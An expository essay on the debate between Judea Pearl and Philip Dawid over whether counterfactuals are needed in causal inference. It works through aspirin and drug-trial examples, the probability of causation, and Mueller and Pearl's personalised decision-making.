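# Judea Pearl and Philip Dawid on counterfactuals in causal inference

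## Two questions about aspirin, and Dawid's case against counterfactuals

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect, such as whether a drug cures people or a smoking ban saves lives, and how large those effects are. Much of the field relies on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if a patient takes a pill and recovers, the counterfactual question is how she would have fared without it. In 2000 the statistician Philip Dawid argued that people who want to know what a treatment will do don't need counterfactuals and can go wrong by using them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl disagreed. Their disagreement later extended to personalised medicine, and it bears on Pearl's claim that human-level AI needs counterfactual reasoning.

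Dawid was a professor in London and then at Cambridge. *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023) describes him as a leading contributor to the foundations of statistics since the 1970s. Pearl, of the University of California, Los Angeles, won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest distinction in computer science, for developing a calculus of probabilistic and causal reasoning.

Dawid (2000) begins *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* with two questions about a headache. "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" looks forward from a possible action to its result, and Dawid classes it as a question about the effects of causes. "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" looks back from a known outcome, and he classes it as a question about the causes of effects. He spends most of the paper arguing that the two questions, though they sound similar,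 need different tools.

The standard notation for both questions goes back to Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s, and Donald Rubin developed it from the 1970s on. Let X = 1 if a person takes aspirin and X = 0 if not, and let Y = 1 if the headache goes and Y = 0 if it stays. Each person then has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with aspirin and Y(0) without it, and nobody can observe both. Someone who took aspirin and lost the headache knows that Y(1) = 1, but whether the aspirin caused this depends on Y(0), which she can't observe because she took the aspirin.

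One might compare aspirin with no treatment by taking it for today's headache and taking nothing for tomorrow's. Liu (2008), in *A Review of Causal Inference*, a master's report that follows Dawid's paper closely, explains that this works only if the person's response doesn't change over time and the earlier treatment has no lasting effect. Comparing two very similar people instead requires assuming that they respond alike. Such assumptions may be safe for a light switch, but they are much less reliable for headaches.

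Pearl ranks causal questions on a three-rung "ladder of causation." The first rung is association, which includes whether people who take aspirin have shorter headaches. The second is intervention, which includes what will happen to someone's headache if they take aspirin. The third is counterfactuals, which includes whether a headache that went away after someone took aspirin would have gone away without it. In these terms, Dawid objects that statisticians use third-rung methods to answer second-rung questions.

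### What a randomised trial leaves open

Statisticians call a quantity identified if a large enough sample of the available kind of data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. If a quantity is not identified, collecting more of the same data will never determine it.

In his lecture *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, Dawid (2020) used a very simple trial in which researchers recruit headache sufferers and randomly give each one aspirin or chalk. The aspirin group shows how outcomes vary among people who take aspirin, which is the distribution of Y(1), and the chalk group does the same for Y(0). The trial identifies both distributions, but not how Y(1) and Y(0) are related within one person, because each participant is observed under only one treatment.

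A numerical example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the outcome is a comfort score two hours after treatment, with higher scores better. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the mean is 50 in the chalk group and 55 in the aspirin group. Suppose also that the trial is large enough that we can ignore sampling error.

Two different accounts of how aspirin affects individuals would produce the same trial data. In the first, the potential outcomes are perfectly correlated and everyone gains exactly 5 points, so a person who would score 42 on chalk would score 47 on aspirin, and a person who would score 63 would score 68. In the second, the potential outcomes are independent, so knowing how someone would do on chalk doesn't help predict how they would do on aspirin. Individual gains still average 5 points, but their standard deviation is about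 14, and about 36% of people do worse with aspirin than without it.

In general, if each group has variance σ² and the potential outcomes have correlation ρ, individual gains have variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). The trial data determine σ² but not ρ.

| Correlation between Y(1) and Y(0) | Standard deviation of individual gains | Share worse off with aspirin | Group means in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 55 and 50 |
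| 0.5 | 10 | 31% | 55 and 50 |
| 0 | 14.1 | 36% | 55 and 50 |

Dawid's own version, as Liu presents it, splits a person's score into three parts: an average for the treatment, a personal component that stays the same under either treatment, and a component specific to that person on that treatment. Three imaginary analysts then divide the variance differently. One assigns all of it to the stable personal component (the first row of the table), another assigns all of it to the component that changes with treatment (the third row), and the last splits it evenly between the two (the second row). Only the total variance is visible in the data, so no result could prove any of them wrong.

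Even a Bayesian who starts with a probability distribution over ρ will finish the trial with the same distribution if it was independent of her opinions about the means and the variance. Any precision in her conclusion about the share of people harmed will therefore come from what she assumed about ρ at the start.

The trial gives some information about the pairing. If the two groups had differed in spread, the data would have ruled out treatment-unit additivity, the assumption that everyone gains the same amount, since adding a constant to every score leaves the spread unchanged. Equal spreads are consistent with that assumption but don't confirm it. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, calls constraints of this sort arbitrary and unfalsifiable.

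Much work with potential outcomes avoids the problem because it estimates the average gain, which is 5 in every row of the table. Dawid concedes this but points out that a researcher can easily run into the problem, for example by using the ratio of a person's headache time on aspirin to the same person's time on chalk, which looks as reasonable a measure as the difference. Half of all headaches might last one hour and half two, with aspirin and with chalk alike. If each person's headache would last equally long either way, everybody's ratio is 1. If instead aspirin turns every one-hour headache into a two-hour one and every two-hour headache into a one-hour one, half the ratios are 2 and half are ½, and they average 1.25. Aspirin then appears to lengthen headaches by a quarter, but the inverse ratio also averages 1.25, so chalk appears to lengthen them by a quarter too.

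### Jeffreys's Law and the charge of fatalism

Dawid thinks something has gone wrong if two analysts can agree about everything observable and still reach different causal conclusions. This violates a principle he calls Jeffreys's Law, under which models that no observation could ever distinguish should lead to the same inferences.

Dawid originally proposed Jeffreys's Law for forecasting, where it is close to being a theorem. He cites a 1962 result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which shows that if two probability models agree on which events have probability zero, their forecasts converge as data accumulate. It then stops mattering which model the forecaster uses. The aspirin analysts' disagreement doesn't disappear in this way, because Y(1) − Y(0) is not a future observation on which their forecasts could converge. They will make the same predictions for every patient they meet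 but still disagree about how many of those patients aspirin harms. In causal inference, Jeffreys's Law has therefore become a rule about which claims scientists should take seriously, and unlike a theorem, such a rule has to be defended.

Dawid defends his position by drawing on Bruno de Finetti, the Italian probabilist, who held that probabilities make sense only for things that somebody could observe, and Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk refutation. The quantity Y(1) − Y(0) meets neither requirement. A person can measure either term alone by taking aspirin, or not taking it, and timing the headache. But no conceivable procedure could measure the difference, because nobody can both take and not take aspirin on the same occasion. Dawid therefore calls much of causal inference "fundamentally metaphysical", though he grants that it has produced valuable work, which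 he credits to researchers' good intuition.

Dawid allows a theory to use unobservable quantities, so long as the conclusions people draw from it concern things they can observe. He objects to a conclusion, such as "36% of patients are worse off", that changes when an untestable assumption changes.

The journal printed seven comments with the paper. George Casella and Stephen Schwartz complained that Dawid was reviving logical positivism, which philosophers had long since abandoned. That doctrine holds that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by logic or can be tested by observation. Dawid answered, in a rejoinder that Liu quotes, that he hoped his arguments would be judged on their merits and not on whether they were fashionable. I think his reply is fair but incomplete.

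Even a reader who rejects positivism has no way to choose between 0% and 36%. Pearl and Dawid still disagree about whether anyone needs that number. In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2000) replied that counterfactuals are both testable and necessary.

Dawid's other objection is that the counterfactual framework is fatalistic, because writing down a pair Y(1), Y(0) for each person treats that person's responses as settled before treatment, "waiting only to be uncovered by suitable experimentation". Arjas (2004) describes the framework similarly, with potential outcomes fixed in advance and randomness coming only from who gets which treatment, as in a sample survey. But after taking the tablet, the sufferer might fall asleep, or the neighbours might start drilling, and either could affect how long the headache lasts. Dawid sees no reason to assume that the outcome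 is already determined when she opens the packet, let alone that a second outcome is determined for the treatment she doesn't receive, and no experiment could test either assumption.

A reader can make the assumption without noticing by taking an equation too literally. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, takes an equation of a kind common in econometrics, Y = μ_X + E, where μ_X is the average outcome under treatment X and E is a random error. The equation doesn't require the assumption if it only describes two bell curves, one for each treatment. But if E is taken to keep its value whichever treatment the person chooses, switching from chalk to aspirin adds exactly μ₁ − μ₀ to everyone's score, which implies perfect correlation. Giving each treatment its own error term allows any correlation, and the data cannot determine which one is correct. Pearl's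 models, which make each outcome a function of its causes and an unobserved background term, have the same mathematical form, so Dawid's objection extends to them.

### Two distributions and a choice

Dawid's alternative is ordinary decision theory. A person with a headache has two options and needs a probability distribution for her outcome under each. If she can regard herself as similar in the relevant respects to the people in the trial, then by taking aspirin she becomes like a member of the aspirin group, and that group's results supply her distribution. By abstaining she becomes like a member of the chalk group. She then decides how much each possible outcome is worth to her, which gives a utility function U, averages U over each distribution, and picks the option with the higher average. (Dawid usually works with losses and picks the lower, which comes to the same thing.)

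Someone who values every point of comfort equally would take the aspirin because her average score would be 55 with it and 50 without it. Someone who cares only about reaching 60, perhaps because she has to give a talk, would also take it, because it raises her chance from 16% to 31%. Neither calculation uses ρ, so the three analysts who disagreed about how many people aspirin harms would all advise both women to take it, as Jeffreys's Law requires.

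Dawid's approach also avoids fatalism. Each distribution describes uncertainty about a single outcome, including the effects of any chance events after the tablet is taken, so nothing has to be settled beforehand. There are no missing data either. Paul Holland had called the impossibility of seeing both potential outcomes the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, and Dawid asks whether it is a problem of causal inference or only of the potential-outcomes approach. The average effect is still 5 points, but its meaning changes slightly. It is now the difference between two averages, whereas Rubin's followers would define it as the average of many individual differences that nobody can see.

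The argument assumes that utility depends only on the outcome the person actually gets. If a doctor thinks it especially bad to harm a patient who would have done well untreated, the doctor's utility depends on both Y(1) and Y(0), and the decision again depends on their unknown correlation. Dawid's method rules out such utilities, and Pearl later challenged this restriction.

Liu also raised a practical objection, that Dawid had worked out his approach only for controlled experiments, while other researchers were already using potential outcomes in many other settings. This was reasonable in 2008 but is a weaker objection now, because Dawid has since covered observational data by adding a variable that marks whether somebody imposed the treatment or it arose naturally. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2021) presents the whole enterprise as "assisted decision-making".

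### Why the headache went

The title of the 2000 paper is broader than its thesis. Dawid calls counterfactual arguments "unnecessary and potentially misleading" only for inference about the effects of causes. He accepts that counterfactuals are relevant to the causes of effects. Someone who asks whether aspirin cured her headache has already seen Y(1) and is asking about Y(0), so comparing future prospects cannot answer her question. Courts face questions of this form when they must decide whether a chemical caused a claimant's illness.

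Dawid warns that the answer may carry an "irreducible degree of ambiguity", even with unlimited data. The comfort scores from a perfect trial are consistent with both perfect correlation and independence between a patient's scores on aspirin and on chalk, and these two assumptions can give opposite answers for the same patient. With perfect correlation, a patient who scored 45 on aspirin would have scored 40 on chalk, so aspirin raised her score by 5 points. With independence, her aspirin score is no guide to her chalk score, so the best guess for her chalk score is the chalk average of 50, and aspirin apparently lowered her score by 5 points.

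The formula Liu reports from the paper covers the cases in between. For a treated person who scored y, the expected gain is y − θ₀ − ρ(y − θ₁), where θ₁ and θ₀ are the average scores with and without treatment. For this patient, that is −5 + 10ρ. If ρ is at least zero, as Dawid assumes in this example, we can conclude only that her expected gain is between −5 and 5.

His remedy is to learn more about the individual. Suppose a blood test before treatment accounts for much of the variation in scores, and people with this patient's reading average 47 on aspirin and 42 on chalk, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group. The same formula, applied to people with her reading, now puts her expected gain between 3 and 5 points. The size of the gain is still uncertain, but aspirin probably helped. A test that predicted each person's score exactly under either treatment would narrow the range to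 a single number. Few areas of medicine have such a test, so in practice the answer to a question about the causes of effects will usually be a range.

Dawid therefore wants to keep the two aspirin questions apart. He considers it inappropriate that Pearl, who examines both in detail, uses the same functional equations for each. Explaining why a headache went away requires assumptions about how Y(1) and Y(0) are related, which should be stated, but deciding whether to take an aspirin doesn't require them.

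## Pearl's reply that counterfactuals can be tested and are needed

Pearl agrees with Dawid that the two aspirin questions are of different types, but disagrees about what follows. He calls the word "counterfactual" a misnomer because such statements have as much empirical content as scientific laws. His example is Ohm's law, V = IR, which relates the voltage across a resistor to the current through it. If an engineer measures 10 volts at 2 amps, the law implies that she would have measured 15 volts had the current been 3 amps. She can't pass both currents through the resistor at once, so the second reading is counterfactual, but she can test the law by turning up the current and reading the meter.

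Her test works because the resistor hardly changes between the two readings. We can therefore test some counterfactuals that follow from Ohm's law, but we still need to know whether patients are stable enough to be tested in the same way.

### Four response types

Pearl next explains where pairs of potential outcomes come from. He writes the outcome as y = f(x, u), where x is the treatment, u is everything else that might affect the outcome, and f is the rule that combines them. This is a small structural causal model, the kind of model Pearl uses throughout his work, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and an unobserved background term. If treatment and outcome are both yes-or-no, only four rules can connect them. However complicated u is, all it can do is put the patient into one of four response types:

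- She recovers with or without treatment: Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 1.
- She recovers only with treatment, which therefore benefits her: Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0.
- She recovers only without treatment, which therefore harms her: Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1.
- She doesn't recover either way: Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 0.

Adding up the probabilities of the background states within each type gives a probability for each pair. Together, these probabilities form the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0), which Dawid calls metaphysical but Pearl derives from ordinary background causes.

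Pearl concedes that the model looks "horridly fatalistic" if u is only the patient's identity, since she then seems doomed to respond in one way. He instead takes u to cover every condition that might affect her response, including those that arise after treatment, such as the neighbours starting to drill. On this view, which Pearl traces to Laplace, nature is deterministic and probabilities reflect our ignorance of the details. He says only quantum phenomena might conflict with it.

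Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, answer that such a u would have to be "fantastically rich". They also point out that a deterministic model can always reproduce the results of a model that includes chance, for both passive observation and interventions, and that many different distributions of u will do this. So a deterministic model's success on such data is no evidence that patients respond deterministically.

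### How likely is it that the treatment worked?

Suppose 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover in a large randomised trial. Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 28 percentage points, which answers the forward-looking question. The backward-looking question is how likely it is that a patient who took the treatment and recovered would not have recovered without it. Dawid and Musio call this the probability of causation.

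The probability of causation depends on how many people the treatment harms. If it harms nobody, the 21% who recover untreated would also recover with treatment, and the other 28% who recover with treatment owe their recovery to it. The probability is then 28/49, or 57%. But the treatment could also harm up to 21% of patients, in which case the share it benefits would be larger by the same amount.

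| Response type | Nobody harmed | Y(1) and Y(0) independent | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 21% | 10% | 0% |
| Recovers only with treatment | 28% | 39% | 49% |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0% | 11% | 21% |
| Doesn't recover either way | 51% | 40% | 30% |
| Probability of causation | 57% | 79% | 100% |

All three populations would produce the same trial results, so the trial shows only that the probability of causation is between 57% and 100%. Getting a single number requires a further assumption, such as monotonicity, which means that treatment never harms anyone who would have recovered without it. Only the first column satisfies monotonicity, and there the probability is 57%. Pearl notes that epidemiologists often use the corresponding formula without clearly stating the conditions it requires.

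Dawid and Musio apply these bounds to court cases. The lower bound on the probability of causation is 1 − 1/RR, where the risk ratio RR is the rate of the outcome with exposure divided by the rate without it. If exposure to a drug more than doubles the risk of a disease, the probability that it caused a particular exposed patient's illness exceeds 50%, which may be enough in a civil case. If exposure less than doubles the risk, the probability may still be above 50%, because the formula gives only a lower bound.

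More data of the right kind can narrow the range. Suppose the researchers had given everyone a blood test before the trial, and half tested positive. Among the positives, 90% recover with treatment and 10% without. Among the negatives, 8% recover with treatment and 32% without. The overall rates are still 49% and 21%, but treatment must harm at least 24% of the negatives, or 12% of all patients. It must therefore benefit at least 40% of all patients, so the probability of causation is at least 40/49, or 82%. That bound applies even to a patient who never had the test, as long as she resembles the people in the trial.

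This example supports Pearl's claim that many counterfactual assumptions have testable implications, because the blood test refuted monotonicity and the 57% that depended on it. Pearl was referring to a different test, which compares trial results with data on people who chose their own treatment. However, learning more about an individual doesn't always narrow the range. For a patient who tested negative, took the treatment and recovered, it is 0% to 100%.

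### A dilemma for Dawid

Dawid warned that conclusions from counterfactual models can depend on assumptions that nobody can test. Pearl replies that this dependence is harmless if the conclusions have no practical consequences. If they do, he argues, people will act on them and learn from the results whether the assumptions were right. Pearl is therefore puzzled that Dawid considers the backward-looking aspirin question both important and untestable.

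But a decision can have serious consequences without producing any evidence about whether it was correct. Dawid and Musio describe a case in which more than 3,000 women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court ruled for Pfizer, but nothing that happens afterwards will show whether a particular woman would have stayed healthy without the drug. As Dawid and Musio put it, there is no unknown event to find out about. She took Lipitor and developed diabetes, and only the connection between the two is uncertain.

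In the rejoinder that Liu quotes, Dawid stresses how easily people can use these models to draw inferences that are "sensitive to purely arbitrary and untestable choices". He would rather use models that don't allow empirically meaningless statements, and he believed at the time that this was always possible. That goes further than his paper, which accepts that questions about the causes of effects require counterfactuals.

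Pearl makes a similar argument against Jeffreys's Law, Dawid's principle that models which no observation could distinguish should lead to the same inferences. He says it reads like a tautology, because if the difference between two inferences matters, whatever makes it matter will also distinguish the models. He suggests Dawid may have meant that if the data so far can't distinguish two models, they should make the same predictions about future observations, including those from new kinds of experiment. This amounts to requiring that a quantity be identified, which Pearl accepts. An ordinary trial doesn't identify the probability of causation, but he thinks a different experiment would.

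### Treating the same people again

Pearl's experiment follows the same people through many headaches. He interprets "Did aspirin cure my headache?" as a question about how likely someone is to benefit from aspirin for her next headache, given that she took it for the last one and recovered. Researchers could then check whether people who recovered after taking aspirin once are more likely than average to benefit from it later.

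We can try this on the trial with 49% and 21% recovery by leaving the patients who recovered with treatment untreated in their next episode and counting how many fail to recover. If each person's response type stays the same, the fraction who fail to recover is the correct probability of causation. It is 57% in the population where treatment harms nobody and 100% in the population with as much harm as possible. An ordinary trial could not have told the two populations apart.

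Now suppose everyone's response type changes at random from one episode to the next. We then can't use a patient's earlier recovery to predict her next episode, so 79% fail to recover without treatment in both populations, as predicted from the experiment. But the probability that treatment caused the first recovery is still 57% in one population and 100% in the other, and we can't learn which population we have by observing any number of further episodes.

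Pearl recognises that his test requires people's characteristics to stay the same over time, and says this assumption can be tested in principle. Researchers could give the same person the same treatment repeatedly. If she recovers on some occasions and not on others, her response type isn't stable. Dawid and Musio think it would be unreasonable in most contexts to expect the same result every time, and say u should normally include information specific to the occasion.

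Pearl's answer to the charge of fatalism makes this problem worse. He included in u everything that might affect the patient during a particular episode, such as whether she fell asleep or heard drilling. Those conditions will differ in the next episode, so the more of them u contains, the less we can learn about the last headache by observing the next one.

Many real cases will lie between these extremes. One patient might have a stable 90% chance of recovering with treatment and a 10% chance without it, with the outcome of each episode a matter of luck. Repeated treatment could reveal both chances. Like the blood test, this would narrow the range for her own probability of causation, here to between 89% and 100%. That range is much narrower than the one from the original trial, but it still leaves the exact probability unknown.

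Pearl also challenges Dawid to express the backward-looking question without counterfactuals. Yet Pearl comes close to doing so himself, because he interprets the question as a forecast about the next episode. Dawid's method can make such forecasts by treating the patient's earlier response as a fact known before the next decision.

Pearl thinks this would be impractical. He argues that most decisions begin with observations that the decision could change, such as a patient's symptoms, and that Dawid would need data over time for every conceivable set of observations. A functional model needs less data because it assumes that the same rule f continues to apply. This is an advantage if the assumption is right.

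### Imaginary numbers and Babylonian astronomers

Pearl distinguishes two kinds of empiricist. A pragmatic empiricist asks only testable questions but will use any theory that helps answer them. A dogmatic empiricist also requires every term in the theory to be testable. Pearl places Dawid among the dogmatists, and says that a strict dogmatist would have to give up negative numbers, because nobody observes a negative quantity in isolation.

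Pearl also compares counterfactuals to imaginary numbers. De Moivre's theorem gives cos nθ as the real part of (cos θ + i sin θ)ⁿ. For n = 2, this gives cos 2θ = cos²θ − sin²θ, which does not contain i. Mathematicians can derive the same formula without i, but nobody concludes that they should ban imaginary numbers.

The comparison works well for average effects, where the unknown relationship between the two potential outcomes drops out of the calculation just as i does. But that relationship does affect the probability of causation, which it can change from 57% to 100%. Dawid objects mainly to conclusions that depend on the relationship, rather than to unobservable terms in general, so he is closer to Pearl's pragmatic empiricist than Pearl suggests.

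Pearl also argues from the history of science. Babylonian astronomers predicted the movements of the heavens far more accurately than their Greek rivals, who speculated about tubes of fire and an earth carried on turtles. But a Greek, Eratosthenes, measured the size of the earth, and Pearl credits the Greek habit of imagining mechanisms. He warns that Dawid's approach would limit causal inference in the Babylonian way, keeping safe predictions and giving up bolder questions. The argument is persuasive about how scientists find new ideas, but Eratosthenes' speculation led to a measurement, whereas no measurement can show how a patient's headache would have progressed without the aspirin she took.

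Pearl's last example comes from trials in which some patients don't take the treatment they were assigned. Suppose nobody in the control group can get the drug, and 21% of that group recover. In the treatment group, 80% of patients take the drug and 20% refuse it, and those who take it and recover make up 45% of the whole group. If everyone took the drug, at least 45% would recover, and as many as 65% would if the drug worked for everyone who refused it. The average effect of the drug is therefore between 24 and 44 percentage points.

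Alexander Balke and Pearl had derived bounds for the general version of this problem, and Dawid accepted them as meaningful. Pearl found this ironic, because the extreme values describe people whose behaviour is deterministic. In the example, the upper limit is reached only if every refuser would be certain to recover on the drug, and the lower limit only if every refuser would be certain not to.

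This doesn't commit Dawid to determinism. The same limits follow from the fact that the refusers' average chance of recovering on the drug must lie between 0 and 1. Dawid and Musio report that in 2003 Dawid derived Balke and Pearl's bounds from a model with chance built in. Pearl had conceded that many such results could have been reached without counterfactuals, but said that "they simply were not". Dawid's derivation came after Balke and Pearl's, which fits Pearl's claim that counterfactuals help researchers make discoveries. But in the rejoinder Liu quotes, Dawid wrote that the counterfactual approach had not yet provided such advantages.

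### Assumptions that connect two worlds

Pearl uses a structural causal model to answer a backward-looking question in three steps. He uses what happened to update the probabilities of the background states u, changes the treatment, and recalculates the outcome while keeping u the same. Dawid and Musio object that what should stay the same is "a matter of imagination rather than science".

Dawid and Musio give the example of American states that sued tobacco companies for the extra healthcare costs that resulted from the companies hiding the dangers of smoking. If the companies had been honest, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, and might have cost the health services more. The states' claim seems to require a world in which people live exactly as long as they actually did but in better health. Dawid and Musio can't see how a structural causal model would hold lifespans fixed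 when the companies' conduct affected them.

Some researchers who use potential outcomes also have doubts about Pearl's models. In *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Richardson and Robins (2023) object to the usual assumption that the background terms of different variables are independent of one another. They say the assumption is untestable and unnecessary for most purposes, and that it lets researchers calculate quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could identify.

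For example, a researcher might ask how patients would fare if they took a drug but their blood pressure stayed where it would have been without the drug. Nobody can run that experiment directly, because it would require knowing, for each patient who took the drug, what her blood pressure would have been on that occasion without it. If the background terms are independent, the researcher can answer the question from data on treatment, blood pressure and recovery, but the answer relies on an assumed connection between two worlds that never occur together.

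Richardson and Robins prefer models in which each assumption concerns the outcomes of a single set of interventions. They show that a reformulated version of Dawid's theory has the same mathematical structure as theirs. So researchers can use potential outcomes and avoid most of what Dawid objects to, as long as they don't assume anything about how one person's outcomes in different worlds are related.

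### Counterfactuals without determinism

Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, offers a compromise. He agrees with Dawid that we shouldn't assume the world is deterministic or add variables that correspond to nothing real, but agrees with Pearl that counterfactuals can still have precise probabilities.

Pearl's method assumes that adding hidden background variables can turn any model containing chance into a deterministic one. Beckers argues that real variables of this kind don't always exist, even if the world is deterministic at the most detailed level. In a game where a die determines the prize, for example, the most basic fact might be which of the six faces comes up. A model that records only whether the die shows a six leaves the prize uncertain when it doesn't. Removing that uncertainty would require a second variable for which of the other five faces came up. Beckers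 requires that each variable can vary independently of the others, so this one would need several possible values even when the die shows a six. But in that case there is no further detail for those values to describe.

Beckers's alternative applies to models that include every cause relevant to the outcome and leave the rest to chance. Once a patient has taken the treatment and recovered, the probability of that outcome becomes 1. Her outcome without treatment never happened, so its probability stays what it was beforehand. If treatment is the only relevant cause in our trial, she had a 21% chance of recovering without it, and the probability of causation is 79%. In effect, Beckers treats Y(1) and Y(0) as independent once the model includes all the causes, because any remaining connection between them would have no basis in anything real.

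Dawid had briefly suggested the same independence assumption in 2000, and Dawid and Musio later worked out the resulting formula. Beckers develops the idea into a general theory and proves that it agrees with a 2024 proposal by Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern.

The answer depends heavily on whether the model is complete. Suppose the blood test result from the earlier example also affects recovery, and that it and the treatment are the only causes. About 92% of the patients who recover with treatment tested positive, and they would have had a 90% chance of not recovering without it. For the rest, that chance was 68%. The probability of causation is therefore 88%, and the earlier figure of 79% is now below the lowest value consistent with the data.

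Beckers acknowledges that it may be very hard in practice to establish that a model is complete. He thinks his approach is most useful for systems people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes, whose designers may know all the relevant causes. Doctors rarely know every cause of a recovery. One doctor might attribute the remaining variation to chance and answer 79%, while another might suspect an undiscovered cause and give a different number. The original trial can't show which doctor is right.

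## Treatment decisions on which the two approaches disagree

The results of the trial in the last section are consistent with the treatment having harmed anywhere from none to 21% of patients. Dawid thinks this uncertainty matters only when we ask why someone recovered. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that it also matters when someone decides whether to take a treatment.

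Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl propose judging a treatment by two probabilities. The probability of benefit is the chance that a patient would survive if treated and die if untreated. The probability of harm is the chance that she would die if treated and survive if untreated. The average effect of treatment on survival is the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm.

### Two drugs with the same average effect

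Suppose 10% of patients die in each arm of a trial comparing a drug with a placebo. The drug might make no difference to whether anyone survives, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Mueller and Pearl also suppose that the drug relieves pain. They expect everyone to accept it for the pain relief in the first case, but think that in the second it would put off patients who don't urgently need that relief.

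Dawid's method treats the two drugs alike, because a patient's chance of dying is 10% whether she takes either drug or neither. If she cares only about pain and survival, she should take whichever drug her doctor offers. But she may think it worse to die from a drug she chose to take than to die of her illness, and only the risky drug could kill her.

The difference also matters to researchers, whatever their values. If the drug is risky, a test that identified whom the drug would kill and whom it would save could prevent every death. If the drug is safe, the 10% who die would die with or without it, so no test could help them.

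Mueller and Pearl show that researchers can sometimes tell which drug they have by also surveying people who were free to choose whether to take it. If everyone in the survey survived, the drug must affect survival, since otherwise 10% would have died whatever they chose. If instead every taker died and every avoider survived, the drug can't save anyone, because a person it saves would have survived if they took it or died if they avoided it, and nobody in the survey did either.

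### A drug that kills some men and no women

Mueller and Pearl's main example is an invented drug for a deadly disease. In its trial, as in the earlier one, 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients survive, and the rates are the same for men and women. Once the drug is on the market, 70% of each sex choose to take it. Among men, the survival rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who don't. Among women, it is 27% for those who take it and 70% for those who don't.

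| Share of everyone surveyed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and survived | 49% | 19% |
| Took the drug and died | 21% | 51% |
| Avoided the drug and survived | 21% | 21% |
| Avoided the drug and died | 9% | 9% |
| All survivors | 70% | 40% |

A man who survives when free to choose, but would have died untreated, must have taken the drug and benefited from it. In the survey, where men chose for themselves, 70% survive, and only 21% would survive if nobody took the drug, so the drug benefits at least 49% of men. It can't benefit more than that, because only 49% survive when everyone takes it. The average effect, 28 percentage points, is the share of men who benefit minus the share harmed, so the drug harms 49 − 28 = 21% of men.

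A woman who benefits from the drug will survive if she takes it and die if she avoids it. In total, 19% of women took it and survived, and 9% avoided it and died, so it benefits at most 28% of women. It also benefits at least 28%, because that is the average effect. It therefore harms no women.

Jin Tian and Pearl derived the general formula in 2000. Let t be the survival rate in the trial's treated group, c the rate in its untreated group, and s the rate among everyone in the survey. The probability of benefit must lie between these limits:

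| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **At least the largest of:** | | |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| t − c | 28% | 28% |
| s − c | 49% | 19% |
| t − s | −21% | 9% |
| **At most the smallest of:** | | |
| t | 49% | 49% |
| 1 − c | 79% | 79% |
| Took it and survived, plus avoided it and died | 58% | 28% |
| t − c, plus took it and died, plus avoided it and survived | 70% | 100% |

Mueller and Pearl chose the numbers so that the upper and lower limits would meet, whereas most real data would leave a range. Unmeasured differences between people who take the drug and people who avoid it help here, because people's choices then carry information about how they would respond to the drug. Statisticians usually distrust surveys like this one because such differences may exist.

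Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take the drug without hesitation, while men face a real decision. If doctors could find a marker for the 21% of men whom the drug would kill, and withheld the drug from them, 70% of men would survive.

Mueller and Pearl also criticise how doctors calculate the "number needed to treat", the number of patients they must treat to prevent one death. The standard formula divides 1 by the average effect, which gives 3.6 for men. Mueller and Pearl instead divide 1 by the probability of benefit, which gives 2. Treating 100 men would prevent 49 deaths and cause 21, so their figure is based on the 49 deaths prevented, while the standard figure is based on the net gain of 28 survivors.

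### Asking men what they would choose

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". It could go wrong if, for example, a doctor gives harm three times as much weight as benefit. For men the drug would score 49 − 3 × 21 = −14, so the doctor would withhold it. Of every 100 men, 21 would survive without the drug, compared with 49 with it.

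Mueller and Pearl leave the weights to the individual, so they aren't committed to this one. But any weight above 1 on harm can lead to more deaths. The probability of benefit equals the average effect plus the probability of harm, so with a weight of w on harm, the drug's score is the average effect minus (w − 1) times the probability of harm. If w is 1, the doctor only compares survival rates, as Dawid would. If w is higher, she may accept more deaths overall in order to cause fewer herself. For these men, she rejects the drug once w exceeds 49/21, or about 2.3.

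Dawid and Senn also argue that doctors can use the survey without counterfactuals. It adds information about which treatment each man would choose, a characteristic doctors can use in the same way as his age or a blood test result.

| Men who would choose to | Share of men | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Avoid the drug | 30% | 0% | 70% |

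The two 70% survival rates come from the survey, and we can work out the zeros from the trial. If nobody takes the drug, the men who would have avoided it account for 21 survivors per 100 men. The trial's untreated group had only 21 survivors per 100, so all the men who would choose the drug must die without it. Similarly, the men who would choose the drug account for all 49 survivors per 100 in the treated group, so the other men must all die if they take it.

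A doctor who compares survival rates will therefore give each man the treatment that man would choose for himself, and 70% will survive. Mueller and Pearl hoped to reach the same 70% by finding a marker, and the man's own preference is such a marker. Under ordinary decision theory, though, the patient's choice isn't always best. By the same arithmetic, all the women who would avoid the drug would survive if they took it, compared with 70% if they didn't. The doctor should recommend the drug to every woman, because 49% of women survive if they all take it and 40% survive if they choose for themselves.

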